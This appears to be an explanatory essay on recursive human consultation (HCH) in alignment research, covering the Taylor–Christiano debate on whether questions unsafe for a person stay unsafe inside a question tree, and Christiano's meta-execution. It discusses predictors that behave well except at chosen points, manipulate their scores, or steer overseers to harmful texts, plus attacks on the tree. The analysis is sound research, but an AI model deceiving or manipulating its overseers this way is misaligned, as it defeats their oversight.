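# Context-independence of unsafe questions in recursive human consultation

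## Question trees, predictors and questions that are dangerous to ask

Recursive human consultation is a proposed way to answer questions that are too hard for one person in one sitting. The person breaks the question into smaller ones and gives them to copies of themselves, who may break them up again. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, study the idea because a machine that imitated the whole process might be far more capable than the person and still reason in ways the person would endorse.

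A skilled manipulator could write a question that deceives or unsettles its reader so badly that the reader's answer can't be trusted. In a short exchange under one of her forum posts, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor argued that a question too dangerous to put to a real person is also dangerous in most places where the copies might meet it during recursive consultation. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, agreed. If they are right, there is some hope of finding the dangerous questions by testing questions one at a time.

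### The question tree

Christiano named the ideal form of the scheme HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his definition, which Pace reproduces in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The questions and sub-questions form a tree. Any version that people could build would have to limit the number of consultations.

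Ought, a research organisation that has worked on dividing thinking into short tasks, gives an arithmetic example of a question tree in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The root question, which comes from outside the tree, is "What is 351 * 5019?" The person at the top has fifteen minutes. They might ask "What is 300 * 5019?", and a separate copy replies 1,505,700. They might then ask for 51 * 5019. The copy that gets this question could ask two further copies for 50 * 5019 and 1 * 5019, add 250,950 to 5,019, and reply 255,969. The person at the top adds the two replies and returns 1,761,669. Each copy working on a question is a node of the tree.

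A node sees its own question, the sub-questions it has asked so far and their answers. It does not see the root question unless the node above wrote it into the text. The copy working on 50 * 5019 doesn't know that its answer will be used to calculate 351 * 5019, or what the other copies are doing. A node also doesn't see how its sub-answers were produced, so the person at the top reads "255,969" but not the addition behind it. Each node is a fresh copy with no memory of the other nodes, and knows only the text in front of it and whatever the person knew to begin with. Ought also describes richer designs in which a node can send follow-up messages or inspect the rest of the tree, but the plain version allows neither.

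Because each node has such a narrow view, a wrong reply from a node in the middle can spoil the final answer if the nodes above it are not careful. The more nodes there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will fail.

### Predictors in place of people

Nobody can copy a person, and paying people to play the copies quickly becomes impractical. A tree in which every node asks two sub-questions, down to twenty levels below the root, has about two million nodes. At fifteen minutes each, that is about sixty years of nonstop work. A real system would instead use a predictor, a program that stands in for the person at each node by predicting their answer. Christiano distinguished this from asking a program to predict the ideal tree's output directly. In his version, the program predicts a person who has consulted the same predicted tree. He thought its results would generally be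 worse, but it is easier to implement.

The real person still answers questions occasionally. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, which describes the same substitution for machines under human supervision, the system flips a heavily biased coin whenever it needs a judgement, and consults the person with a probability of about 0.001%. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. The rare real consultations give the predictor something definite to predict and supply it with training data. Because the machine never waits for the reply, the person can spend hours on it even when the machine has to act within seconds.

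Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a small working system along these lines in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They recorded an expert breaking up questions and combining the sub-answers, and trained a "human predictor" on those records. The predictor then took the expert's place and answered new questions, using several copies of a second model to answer the sub-questions. The second model learned to give the same answers directly, which made it a better assistant for the next round. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the expert, though only one level of the tree ever runs at a time. The predictor has to keep learning throughout because the sub-answers it responds to keep changing.

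Learning the tasks directly took tens of millions of examples, while learning how to break them up took tens of thousands. But the expert in these experiments was a hand-coded algorithm, and the five tasks were toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. The results suggest that a predictor can learn to take over the expert's part with relatively little data when the expert is simple and regular. They have no bearing on dangerous questions, because a question cannot flatter or frighten an algorithm.

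### One human answer a day

If a predictor gives nearly all the answers, the choice of which questions go to the real person matters a great deal. Christiano posed this as an open problem in January 2016. Each day a system answers 100,000 questions, and the person has time to answer exactly one of them. A day is bad unless all 100,000 predictions are acceptably good. The aim is to choose the person's questions so that there are as few bad days as possible, even if the predictor's errors are adversarial, meaning placed where they do the most damage. (Choosing one's own training questions is called active learning.) For simplicity, Christiano assumed the questions come from the same distribution every day.

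His numbers use log loss, a penalty measured in bits that is higher when the predictor gave a lower probability to the person's actual answer. He assumed that some reference predictor exists whose predictions are always acceptable. Any predictor whose expected loss over a day is within one bit of the reference's is then acceptable too. Over any sequence of training answers, the total loss of the predictor in use is at most ten bits higher than the reference's.

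Suppose now that the system picks the day's question for the person at random. On a bad day the predictor is at least one bit worse than the reference, but that whole bit may come from a single prediction out of 100,000. A random question then uncovers, on average, one hundred-thousandth of a bit. Uncovering all ten bits can therefore take 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, which is more than 2,700 years.

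Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. In his worst case, there are many equally probable models of the person, each making exactly one idiosyncratic prediction. Ten bits correspond to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such models. Each answer from the person then rules out at most one faulty model, so ruling them all out takes about a thousand answers. He would have been very happy with that guarantee, or with any bound that did not grow with the number of questions per day.

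A method is already known for the special case in which the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about the person and at least a thousandth of them are as good as the reference. Each day, the system can ask the person the question on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, which gives at most 1,000 bad days. Christiano did not see how to extend this method to a predictor whose workings are opaque. Such a predictor could generate questions that it predicts it will answer badly, but a bad score on one of them may reflect either a flaw in the predictor or an answer from the person that the reference would also have missed.

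### A bad prediction deep in the tree

Christiano was more interested in a tree-structured version. Each day there is a separate prediction problem for every string of up to 100 bits, or roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ problems. The system never uses more than a tiny fraction of them, but the day can still go badly just because the predictor *would* answer one of the problems badly if it came up.

He illustrated this with a person who wants to know how many 100-bit primes there are, meaning primes with 100 binary digits. Each string has its own question, which is how many of these primes begin with it. To answer the question for 10, the person might ask about 100 and 101 and add the two numbers. Suppose the predictor gives an unreasonably large number for 100100. If it can also predict that it will do so, its answer for 10010 includes the inflated figure, as do its answers for 1001, 100, 10 and 1, and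 after six steps the error reaches the root. This can happen even if the system never asks anyone about 100100, because the predictor takes its own bad answer into account when it guesses what the person would say higher up.

Random checks are impractical at this size. If only one prediction is bad, a random check has a one in 2.5 × 10³⁰ chance of finding it, and the million bad days of the flat problem grow in proportion to the number of questions. A designer facing such a tree has good reason to look for places where predictions conflict instead of sampling at random. Christiano thought the tree version was harder to formalise and to solve, and wrote that an impossibility result would be a real challenge to his plan for bootstrapping from human answers.

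### The "weird" question

Taylor's post, *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, describes what can go wrong with that search. She simplified the problem to a set of predictors of which one is good and the others may be "arbitrarily evil", with nobody knowing which is which. The system looks for questions on which the predictors disagree, puts those to the person, and drops the predictors that turn out wrong. An evil predictor can exploit this by agreeing with the good one on every ordinary question, then disagreeing on purpose about a "weird" question that harms the person who reads it.

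The search puts a question to the person when the predictors disagree about the answer, so an evil predictor can choose what the person reads by disagreeing with the others. For example, a text might convince almost any reader that an honest answer will get somebody killed. Nobody would normally ask this question, but if one predictor predicts that the person would answer yes and the rest predict no, the search flags it as worth a real answer and the person reads it. The evil predictor may well be dropped once the person answers, but by then the person has already read the text.

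Christiano had already raised the possibility that a predictor could be evil. A very powerful predictor may be unable to tell whether its observations come from the ordinary world or from a simulation, which could be run by somebody with their own aims. A predictor that gives weight to the simulation possibility might predict well nearly always and go wrong only at a few strategically chosen points. Christiano saw this as a reason to find those points quickly, since a single real answer at one of them would rule the simulation out. Taylor saw that the same points could be traps for the person answering. She thought it "not unlikely" that one of the predictors would be evil.

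This premise is speculative, but a milder form of the problem does not depend on it. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) points out that learners that choose their own training questions may end up asking people "weird" questions instead of informative ones, even without any malice. One partial remedy is to draw the questions only from a realistic model of what people ask. Questions that are weird by accident mostly waste the person's time. A question that harms its reader generally arises only when something is selecting for harm.

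The danger also depends heavily on how many questions the search can reach. In a later edit to her comments, Taylor granted that Christiano's original proposal would work fine with 100,000 questions. She had been picturing around two to the power of a million, the number of possible texts a million bits long, which is about the length of a novella. An evil predictor has little to choose from among 100,000 questions that arrived in ordinary use, but among all possible novellas it can pick the worst one. A large set of questions is dangerous only if the search is free to land on almost any text. The prime-counting tree is enormous, but every question in it only asks for a number. Taylor's own proposal was to consult the person only on questions that come up in normal use.

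### What makes a question unsafe

Taylor wrote that the weird question "causes bad results" when the person receives it, but did not say who suffers them. For the tree, an unsafe question is best understood as a text that makes its reader answer in a corrupted or manipulated way. The text about the honest answer that kills is unsafe in this sense. A very hard question is not unsafe just because the person gets it wrong, since an honest mistake leaves their judgement intact. Ought describes a similar failure, in which material would cause a human worker to "malfunction" on looking at it, and suggests that the worker might avoid this by examining the material in pieces.

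The harm an answer does to other people is separate from the harm a question does to its reader. A chemist can read a request for a nerve agent recipe without any damage to their judgement, but releasing the recipe could still kill people. Answers can also do harm inside the tree, because the node above reads every answer, and an answer can manipulate that node even if the question was innocent. Testing the question on a reader would catch this only if somebody also examined the answer.

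Replacing the person with a predictor gives only partial protection from unsafe questions. No human reads the text at a predicted node, so nobody gets hurt there. But an accurate predictor outputs what the person would have said, even if that answer would have been corrupted. Arbital traces every failure of a system with a strong predictor either to the predictor or to something that would also have gone wrong under real human oversight. Unsafe questions belong to the second category, so a better predictor does not remove them. When the system puts an unsafe question to the real person, it can harm that person and spoil the training data. At a predicted node, the question can produce a bad answer, which the node above uses like any other answer.

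## The view that an unsafe question is unsafe wherever it is asked

Taylor posted *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* on 17 February 2016, about six weeks after Christiano set out his problem, in which a human gives one answer a day. She kept his aim of imitating the person almost as well as the one good predictor could, but changed where the person's questions come from. Three comments followed, two of them Christiano's. Taylor defended her scheme in one sentence of her own comment by claiming that an unsafe question is also unsafe inside the tree.

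### Asking only where good predictors disagree

In Taylor's scheme, the system answers each question before it receives the next. Suppose someone asks whether a contract allows early repayment. If every predictor with a good record gives yes a probability of about 90%, the system answers yes. If one of them gives yes only 20%, the system asks the person, gives the person's answer, and scores all the predictors against it. When the system decides whether to consult the person, it ignores predictors that keep scoring badly.

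Taylor compared this to "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in which a program must either predict accurately or signal that it can't. She hoped to prove that the number of consultations would grow not much faster than the number of predictors. Her follow-up, *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, estimates that with K predictors, one of them correct, such a learner consults the person on the order of K/ε² times, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is how far its probabilities may differ from the correct predictor's. For 100 predictors and an ε of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 consultations, or 27 years at one a day. She adds that such guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a short list of predictors or a class of linear ones.

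The scheme protects the person because a single predictor can't influence the wording of a question. It can only affect whether the person sees the question, by disagreeing. An evil predictor can still wait for a harmful question to turn up. Taylor thought this gave it little power, because a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to be bad for the person "if the rest of the system is set up correctly". That condition matters because, if strangers can send questions to the system, some may write harmful ones on purpose, and an evil predictor then only has to disagree when one arrives.

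If the system waits for questions to arrive, the predictors may disagree when it can't stop to ask the person. Taylor's partial solution was to guess which questions will come up later, look for one on which the predictors disagree, and ask the person in advance. This brings back a search, so she wanted the search to be weak, meaning that it should not look inside the predictors or go through a huge number of possibilities. The question it finds will then have low mutual information with the predictors' internals, which means that a predictor's inner workings have little influence on which question the search finds.

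If the search picks from 1,000 candidate questions that somebody drew up without looking at the predictors, their influence on the choice is at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten, bits. An evil predictor could perhaps get the worst of the thousand asked, but ten bits are far too few to compose a manipulative page of text. In a search over all texts a million bits long, the choice can carry a million bits, which is enough to determine every word.

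### Christiano's objection and Taylor's reply

In the first comment under *a scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Christiano pointed out that the systems he was considering depend implicitly on their answers to a very large number of questions. His example was tree-structured problems, of which the prime-counting tree is one. A system that waits for questions to arrive would never check a bad prediction deep in such a tree, and one that searches the tree is again searching an enormous set. Christiano therefore doubted that Taylor's scheme could avoid the harmful questions she was worried about. He also noted Taylor's own point that the underlying learning problem was insoluble, so there seemed to be two separate problems.

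Taylor answered by asking why anyone would want such a tree. She agreed that it would be bad if a tree were so large that it contained questions unsafe to ask a real person. But she argued that if a question is unsafe to ask a real person, "most ways of asking the question within the tree structure are also unsafe". The designer must keep such questions out of the tree in any case, because the predicted copies would give corrupted answers to them. If the designer succeeds, the real person can safely answer any question in the tree, and its size no longer endangers them.

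### Why a copy should react as the person does

Taylor wrote only that an unsafe question "seems" to be unsafe wherever it is asked. The best reason to think so is her description of the person in *Predicting HCH using expert advice* as a function, H: String → ΔString, which takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each possible answer. The text is the function's only input, so a question's position in the tree cannot affect how a copy of the person answers it.

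Suppose a certain text, when the person reads it alone, gets them to recommend whatever the writer wants 95 times in 100. A fresh copy of the person nineteen levels down the tree has the same memories and reads the same text. It receives nothing else, so it will also make the recommendation 95 times in 100. The same is true of every node that receives the text, so a text that is unsafe when the person reads it alone is unsafe anywhere in the tree.

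Taking a vote does not help much either. Taylor's follow-up mentions that a system could put the same question to several predicted copies and take the majority answer, so that local errors don't spread. This works against occasional errors, but if each copy has a 95% chance of being misled, a majority of five will be misled about 99.9% of the time.

The argument compares the node with a person in the same starting state. Someone who takes an isolated test may be tired, remember yesterday's questions, or know that it is a test, none of which is true of a fresh copy. The text must also be the same, word for word. A node that wants to ask about dangerous material could paraphrase it or pass it on in pieces, and the function H may answer a different text quite differently. Taylor's "most ways" allows for such cases, although she did not discuss them.

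She did mention one exception, in a question to Christiano, where a tree processes an answer with a computer program instead of showing it to a person. For example, to find out how many of a million advertisements would deceive the reader, a program could show each one to a predicted copy and count the copies that are deceived. The tree would contain unsafe questions by design, but the final count could still be correct, because a program that only counts can't be persuaded. The advertisements would still corrupt the predicted readers, but no copy further up the tree would read what those readers wrote. The designer of such a tree can't assume that the real person could safely read every question.

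### The disagreement search

Taylor then described how to find the node where two predictors diverge. She first changed the format of the tree so that a person who receives a question X either answers it or returns a pair of texts, Y and Z. If they return a pair, the system gives Y to a second tree, appends the answer to Z, and gives the combined text to a third tree. The third tree's answer is the answer to X.

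In the plain tree, what a node does depends on both its question and the replies it has read. In Taylor's format, the person instead stops after writing Y and Z, and a different copy reads the reply as part of a new question. Each copy reads one text and acts once. Any context from a reply is therefore inside a question, where an isolated test could in principle examine it. The drawback is that Z has to contain everything the next copy needs to know.

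The search relies on comparing two things at each node. For a predictor P, let P(X) be what it expects the person to do with X, and let T(X) be the answer that comes back from X if P stands in for the person at every node below as well. If P(X) is an answer, T(X) is that answer. If P(X) is a pair, then

T(X) = T(Z ++ T(Y)),

where "++" joins two texts.

An example is a tree with three levels and two predictors, A and B. The root question is how many seconds there are in a leap year. Both predict that the person at the root will first ask for the number of hours and then have the reply multiplied by 3,600. Both also predict that the copy asked about hours will ask for the number of days and have that multiplied by 24. But B predicts that the person will think a leap year has 336 days.

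| Level | Question | The copy's move | Answer with A | Answer with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many seconds are there in a leap year? | Returns a pair | 31,622,400 | 29,030,400 |
| 2 | How many hours are there in a leap year? | Returns a pair | 8,784 | 8,064 |
| 2 | Multiply this by 3,600: (number of hours) | Answers | 31,622,400 | 29,030,400 |
| 3 | How many days are there in a leap year? | Answers | 366 | 336 |
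| 3 | Multiply this by 24: (number of days) | Answers | 8,784 | 8,064 |

The search starts at the root, where the two final answers differ. Both predictors predict the same pair for the person there, so the fault must lie further down. The search moves to Y, the question about hours, where the answers are 8,784 and 8,064. Both predictors again predict the same pair, so the search moves on to the question about days. Here the answers are 366 and 336, and both predictors predict that the person will answer directly, so this is where their predictions differ. The system asks the real person how many days there are in a leap year. The person says 366, and B loses points.

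Suppose instead that B predicts the right number of days but also predicts that the person will multiply incorrectly and write 8,748 instead of 8,784. The search reaches the question about hours as before. This time both predictors give 366 days for a leap year, so the disagreement must come from the other half of the pair. The system joins 366 to the second text and asks the person to multiply 366 by 24.

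At every step the search goes down a level or stops, so it visits at most one node per level. In the two-million-node tree described earlier, it visits no more than 21 nodes and then asks the person a single question. This saves the person time, but the system still needs the answers that each predictor's tree would give along the way. A tree as large as the prime-counting one could not be run in full, so the system would have to rely on each predictor's forecast of its own tree's answers.

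Taylor noted that the search works only when a disagreement reaches the root. If B answers a question wrongly and the copies above it ignore that answer, the two final answers match and the search never starts. The error does no harm to the current root question, but it could affect the next one.

### Who writes the questions that reach the person

The search solves the problem Taylor raised in her post, because an evil predictor can't write the text that the person ends up reading. The root question comes from outside. The search goes from X to Y only if both predictors expect the person to write that same Y. It goes on to the second half of the pair only if they also agree on Z and on the answer to Y, in which case the combined text is the same for both. Every question the search reaches therefore occurs in both predictors' trees, including the good predictor's if one of them is good. If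 an evil predictor invents a manipulative Y, it disagrees with the good one at the node above and the search stops there, so the person receives X and never sees the invented Y.

An evil predictor can still influence which of the good tree's questions the person gets. It can agree with the good predictor at two million nodes and disagree only at the one where the text is harmful, provided the difference reaches the root. Taylor therefore made the search conditional on there being no unsafe question in the tree, or in a sample of it. This condition is stricter than the tree itself needs, because the real person can't unread a harmful text, whereas a copy higher in the tree may notice a corrupted answer and discard it.

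The reasoning above also assumes that each predictor gives a single answer. Real predictors give probabilities, and two can be close enough to count as agreeing even though one gives a small chance to a harmful text that the other would never produce. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* describes an idea of Christiano's that would help with this. For each possible answer, the system takes the lowest probability that any credible predictor gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. The aim is to give no answer more than (1 + ε) times the probability that the correct predictor gave it, so that a harmful text to which the correct predictor gives almost no probability remains very unlikely.

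### When no single question shows the error

Taylor's follow-up also describes errors that this kind of search can't find. Suppose the person would answer either 0 to question *a* and 1 to question *b*, or 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*, and the predictor can't distinguish the two cases. It can reasonably give each answer a probability of 50%. The person's answers always sum to 1, but a tree that predicts the two answers separately and adds them will return 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter of the time.

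A predictor that accounted for the link between the two answers would still assign 50% to each answer on its own. No single consultation can therefore show which of the two predictors is better, and a search for disagreement at one node at a time would find none. The system could ask the person both questions together, but this takes more work, and in a large tree the links may involve a great many answers. Taylor wrote that she had "basically given up" on predicting large trees of human answers with untrusted predictors, because a bad predictor has too many ways to alter such links unnoticed.

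She still thought a tree of separately predicted answers would be useful, and reported that Christiano was also optimistic about it. Its nodes are more like a team of clones with slightly different personalities than exact copies of one person. If the system lacks information about Bob's favourite colour, queries for it from two nodes may return different answers.

The differences between clones also weaken the fresh-copy argument a little. For example, a text might manipulate only people who are easily flattered, and a predictor might be 50% sure that Bob is one of them. If he is not, he can read the text safely in an isolated test, but about half the copies that read it in the predicted tree would give a corrupted answer, at least until the predictor has learned from Bob's reply. Similarly, a text that is unsafe for the real Bob might leave half the copies unaffected. A person's response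 in isolation is therefore good evidence of how the nodes will respond, but no longer a guarantee, and it becomes better evidence as the predictor learns more about the person.

Predictors could also manipulate their scores. In a note added to the follow-up, Taylor called the whole picture of predictions within ε of a good one "pretty sketchy". An adversarial predictor might use all its computing power on one class of questions, outperform the good predictor there, and get it removed if the system uses those questions for scoring. The remaining predictors could then give the same wrong answer, and the search would find no disagreement.

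### What Christiano conceded

Christiano replied, "I agree, and retract my complaint." He added that the hierarchical structure made the problem more subtle but did not rule out Taylor's approach. He didn't explain the subtlety or give any reasons for agreeing beyond those she had offered. Both had thought hard about the problem and found the claim plausible, but neither proved it.

He did raise a second problem, which was that he wanted to "synthesize potentially problematic data in advance". He gave his reason in *Active learning for opaque predictors*, the forum summary he had posted on 3 January, where he distinguished between a system that keeps making bad predictions about situations it rarely or never meets and one for which a few bad predictions are enough to cause a catastrophe. He considered the first case more important and more fundamental. In the second case, though, the person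 has to see the dangerous question before it comes up in use. A system that waits for real questions, or for a disagreement in the tree it is already using, may find the error too late.

Inventing questions in advance gives the search back some of the freedom that Taylor had taken away. Christiano acknowledged that her technique would not quite work for invented questions. He suggested forcing them to closely resemble the questions that will actually appear, which he thought a designer would want to do anyway, but he did not say how.

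## The view that the danger depends on how the content is presented

Taylor argues that a copy of the person should react in the same way as the person when it reads the same text. This argument does not address a tree that works on a dangerous text without showing all of it to anyone. Christiano proposed such a tree in October 2016, eight months after his exchange with Taylor. He hoped that a group of copies could be harder to manipulate than any one of them, and called the problem of building such a group security amplification.

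### Making bad inputs harder to find

Christiano assumed that everyone has weak points. Trickery, threats or a bug in the interface can make a sensible person judge badly, and an accurate predictor of that person will reproduce the bad judgments. He preferred to measure this weakness by how hard it is to find a bad input, rather than by the share of all possible inputs that are bad, because bad inputs may be so rare that nobody would meet one by chance, while a skilled manipulator could still write one in an afternoon.

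The task is to combine many copies of a system that answers in a second into a slower system that takes a day and is much harder to attack. A learning program then produces a fast imitation of the slower system, and the process repeats. Christiano wanted each round to multiply the attacker's work instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Twenty rounds make an attack about a million times harder if each round doubles the work, but only 21 times harder if each round adds the original amount again.

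Christiano did not want the system to depend on discovering its own weak points. A very capable tree might find them and guard against them, but that doesn't help a weak system early in the process, or one whose attackers are smarter than it is. The method also needs a fairly secure starting point, which a person would not be if random inputs often corrupted them. He thought people are secure enough for this because other people can't reliably exploit them.

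### Why a vote among copies does not help

A few days earlier he had described a related problem, reliability amplification, in which copies that occasionally fail are combined into a group that fails less often. He imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to see the world destroyed, and wanted a group of copies that would do so on only one day in a billion. In his scheme, three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

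If each copy has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, two or more of the three go wrong only about 0.03% of the time. When a single copy goes wrong, the other two still have to recognise each other's proposals as good. In an example Christiano gave, each copy picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. The copies with good answers have no way to agree, so the group can't get its failure rate below 1%.

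The scheme also requires failures to be independent of the input. Christiano pointed out that a clever argument that convinces one copy to sabotage the group will convince all ten copies that read it. This vote therefore fails for the same reason as a majority vote among predicted copies. Protecting against such an argument requires changing what the copies read.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, uses messages that contain ordinary text and pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or for copies of the person. Ought introduces pointers because a person can't take in a list of a million elements but can give instructions about it. Christiano also wanted them for security, because they let a node work with something it hasn't read.

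Suppose somebody gives the tree a long document about a historical event and asks whether the event was a cause of the Great Depression. The top node reads only "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", where [a] is a pointer to the document. It can open the pointer, create a new copy, message a copy and read its reply, or finish by replying. It asks a new copy, "When did [a] happen?" That copy doesn't read the whole document either. It might have other copies check one sentence each for a date, and then reply "1934". The top node knows that the Depression began in 1929, so it answers no without learning what the event was.

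Each tree starts with a budget of, say, a billion operations. Viewing or sending a message uses one operation, and a node that runs out has to reply immediately. The tree can even produce its final output in small pieces, with one question for the first character of the answer, another for the rest, and so on down to yes-or-no questions.

Some nodes at the bottom of the tree read the attacker's own words, but each reads only a few. What any other node reads depends partly on the attacker, who chose the original input, and partly on the other copies, who choose what to pass on and try not to write anything that would corrupt a reader. Christiano hoped the attacker would have to do extra work to overcome the copies' efforts.

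He later sketched a more formal reason for this hope. Suppose that the complexity of questions can be measured, and that the simplest question able to corrupt a person has complexity k_A. Suppose also that the tree can break any question into simpler ones until it reaches basic questions of a lower complexity, k_0. If the tree receives a question of complexity k_A, its nodes see only simpler questions, all of which are safe. The simplest attack on the tree must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on a person, provided that a group of uncorrupted copies behaves well as a whole.

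To define complexity, he imagined picking questions at random by various sensible methods. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so unlikely questions count as complex. Half the time, he would pick a random question and then take one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. A sub-question therefore collects probability from every question that leads to it. "When did [a] happen?" might come from a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or thousands of other things.

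When each question leads to N sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than its parent if the parent's probability is less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of all the questions that could have led to the sub-question. With N = 16, the limit is 1/32, so the sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent. A node that copies the attacker's whole text into its sub-question leaves out almost nothing, so we can't expect the sub-question to be any safer. Christiano wrote that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use" but expected that a better one could be found.

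### A phrase, an argument and an intuition

Christiano tested the idea on three imagined weaknesses. He said it seemed plausible that meta-execution would deal with them, but that he could not argue this convincingly for any of them.

In the first case, a person fails badly if they read, or even think of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". Revealing the text one letter at a time would not protect them, because after "not playing so" they might guess the rest. In meta-execution, a sentence such as "Anna is not playing solitaire" arrives as a pointer to a list of characters. Some copies of the person group the characters into words. For each word, a copy that has seen it represents it and can answer questions about it. Another copy learns that the sentence means [x] has the property [y]. Further copies work out that [y] is the absence of [z], and that [z] means performing the action [w] at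 the moment. Between them, the copies understand the sentence, but none of them has to put the three words together.

The attacker now has to get a copy to write the phrase itself. Christiano thought this much harder, because the copies can vary their wording at random, which makes it difficult to force a particular unusual phrase out of them. The phrase may still turn up by accident in a long computation, but reliability amplification can reduce such random failures. The method would not work if the fatal phrase were as common as "one more", but Christiano thought that a person with that weakness was not secure enough to start from. Not every message needs to be handled word by word at first. The first round can divide a thousand-word message into sentences, and later rounds can divide the sentences into words.

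The second weakness is to unreasonably compelling arguments, which convince readers without giving them good reason to be convinced. They would probably be written by something more intelligent than a person, and in the extreme case could lead people to adopt almost any position. Handling single words carefully doesn't help, since somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested judging it in the abstract, with questions such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?", and then checking whether the sequence of steps should have persuaded anyone. His test was whether a person who fully understood how they had been convinced would still think they should have been.

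A bad argument can pass this check in two ways. First, one of the steps may be unreasonably convincing, in which case the tree can divide it further, just as it divides a sentence into words. Second, every step may be sound in isolation while the abstract summary of them is misleading. To exploit this, the attacker needs an argument that convinces the reader, a summary of it that also convinces, a convincing summary of how the reader judged that summary, and so on. Christiano found the second possibility more interesting and was not sure what to make of such an argument.

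He conceded that such an argument, if it exists, would be a real obstruction, because attacking the system would never become harder than finding that one argument, no matter how many rounds of security amplification the designer carried out. But he struggled to think of a plausible example, and suggested that an argument which survives all this scrutiny may be convincing for reasons the person endorses. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the endorsement depends on the same person's judgement at every level, so any blind spot they have about what counts as a good reason will also affect the summaries.

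The third weakness is a faulty intuition. People can answer some questions within twenty seconds without being able to explain how, and a few of these answers may be very unreliable. Christiano's example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes the reader panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could try to build a case that depends entirely on such an intuition.

Since the copies can't divide the intuition itself, they have to protect themselves through how they use it. They can ask the question in many versions with the details changed, check an abstract description of the question for signs that the intuition may be unreliable, compare reactions to similar cases, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. The attacker then needs an intuition that fails in the same direction across many versions, gives no sign of being suspect, and still carries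 enough weight to decide the matter. But some copy has to consider the troubling question itself, and asking it in a hundred versions exposes a hundred copies. Taylor's claim applies in full to those copies, so the protection has to come from how other copies use their answers.

### What the method gives up

Christiano later added a note to his account of security amplification. He still found the basic approach plausible, but wrote that it was now clear meta-execution could not work on its own. He did not explain why in the note.

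Meanwhile, in the 2018 forum thread *Prize for probable problems*, he had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his wider plan was doomed. He wrote there that an earlier comment had made him lower his goals for security amplification, although he believed the overall scheme survived in a slightly different form. The largest award, $5,000, went to the researcher Wei Dai and the discussion around his post, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility here roughly means being helpful to users and keeping them in control.

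Dai's argument starts from translation. Good translators rely on knowledge that they can't put into words and can use only when they see a whole sentence. Christiano accepted that a tree that never shows anyone a whole sentence will translate worse, and that after enough rounds it might be left with advice such as looking words up in a dictionary. Dai argued that understanding a request and noticing what its writer would object to depend on the same kind of knowledge. Copies that see only fragments would take requests too literally, often without realising that a sentence could mean something else. Dividing a text may therefore remove both its power to manipulate readers and their ability to understand it.

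A commenter called eric_langlois won $3,000 for a different objection, which Christiano described as an intuition pump. The commenter accepted that narrow views may protect each node but argued that the system as a whole can still be attacked. Meta-execution can carry out any computation. One pointer could hold the data of a simulated computer and another its current position, while the nodes performed one trivial step after another. If an input caused the tree to run it as a program, it could then produce any output the attacker wanted, without any node reading anything corrupting.

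He admitted that a particular tree need not be open to this, but thought that any tree useful for general questions probably would be. Computer systems often turn out to be more programmable than their designers intended. In return-oriented programming, for example, a well-known attack, the attacker strings together fragments of a program's own code. William Saunders added that nodes with a narrow view may be worse at noticing such an input.

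### The same text and the same content

Taylor's claim and Christiano's proposal are compatible if one distinguishes a text, which is an exact string of words, from its content, which is what the words convey. A tree can pass the content on in other forms, such as a summary, single sentences or a set of pointers. The same text may be equally dangerous to every copy that reads it, even if its content would be harmless when read in pieces.

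For example, a fraudulent letter might be so well written that almost everyone who reads it to the end wants to help the sender. The root question is whether the letter asks for money. In an isolated test, the person reads the whole letter, becomes eager to protect the sender, and answers no. The test correctly marks the letter as unsafe for that reader. A plain tree whose top node receives the full letter would fail in the same way. A meta-execution tree could instead show each sentence to a different copy of the person, ask whether that sentence requests a payment, and pass only the yes or no upwards. If no sentence is manipulative by itself, the tree gives the right answer, even though a designer relying on the isolated test would have excluded the letter.

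This view affects only the half of context-independence which holds that whatever is unsafe alone is also unsafe in the tree. That claim remains true of nodes that read the text, but it can be false of a tree that only has to deal with the content. Taylor's phrase "most ways" allows for such cases. The mistake in these cases is a false alarm, so the designer loses some useful questions but nobody is harmed.

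Christiano stated that identical copies fall for the same argument, that a tree can process an input no single node has read, and that this may make the input harder to use as a weapon. The distinction between text and content and the point about false alarms are inferences from those statements that he did not draw himself. They hold only as far as his method works. A faulty intuition, for instance, cannot be split into smaller pieces to hand out, and in that case rejecting the question may be the right decision.

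It also seems to follow that a designer who uses meta-execution should test the short messages that nodes read instead of the full text. The fresh-copy argument applies again to those messages, and a disagreement search would give the real person one of them, never the complete letter. But the copies write most of these messages while the tree is running, in response to earlier replies, so the designer can't collect them all beforehand.

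## The view that harmless-looking questions can do harm together

If an isolated test gives a false alarm, the designer loses one question. A question that passes the test and then leads to a corrupted answer is a more serious problem. Several critics of the question tree have described how this could happen. In their cases, the person can safely read the root question on its own, and the harm starts with something that copies of the person write, ask or repeat further down the tree.

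### An innocuous message that leads to a harmful question

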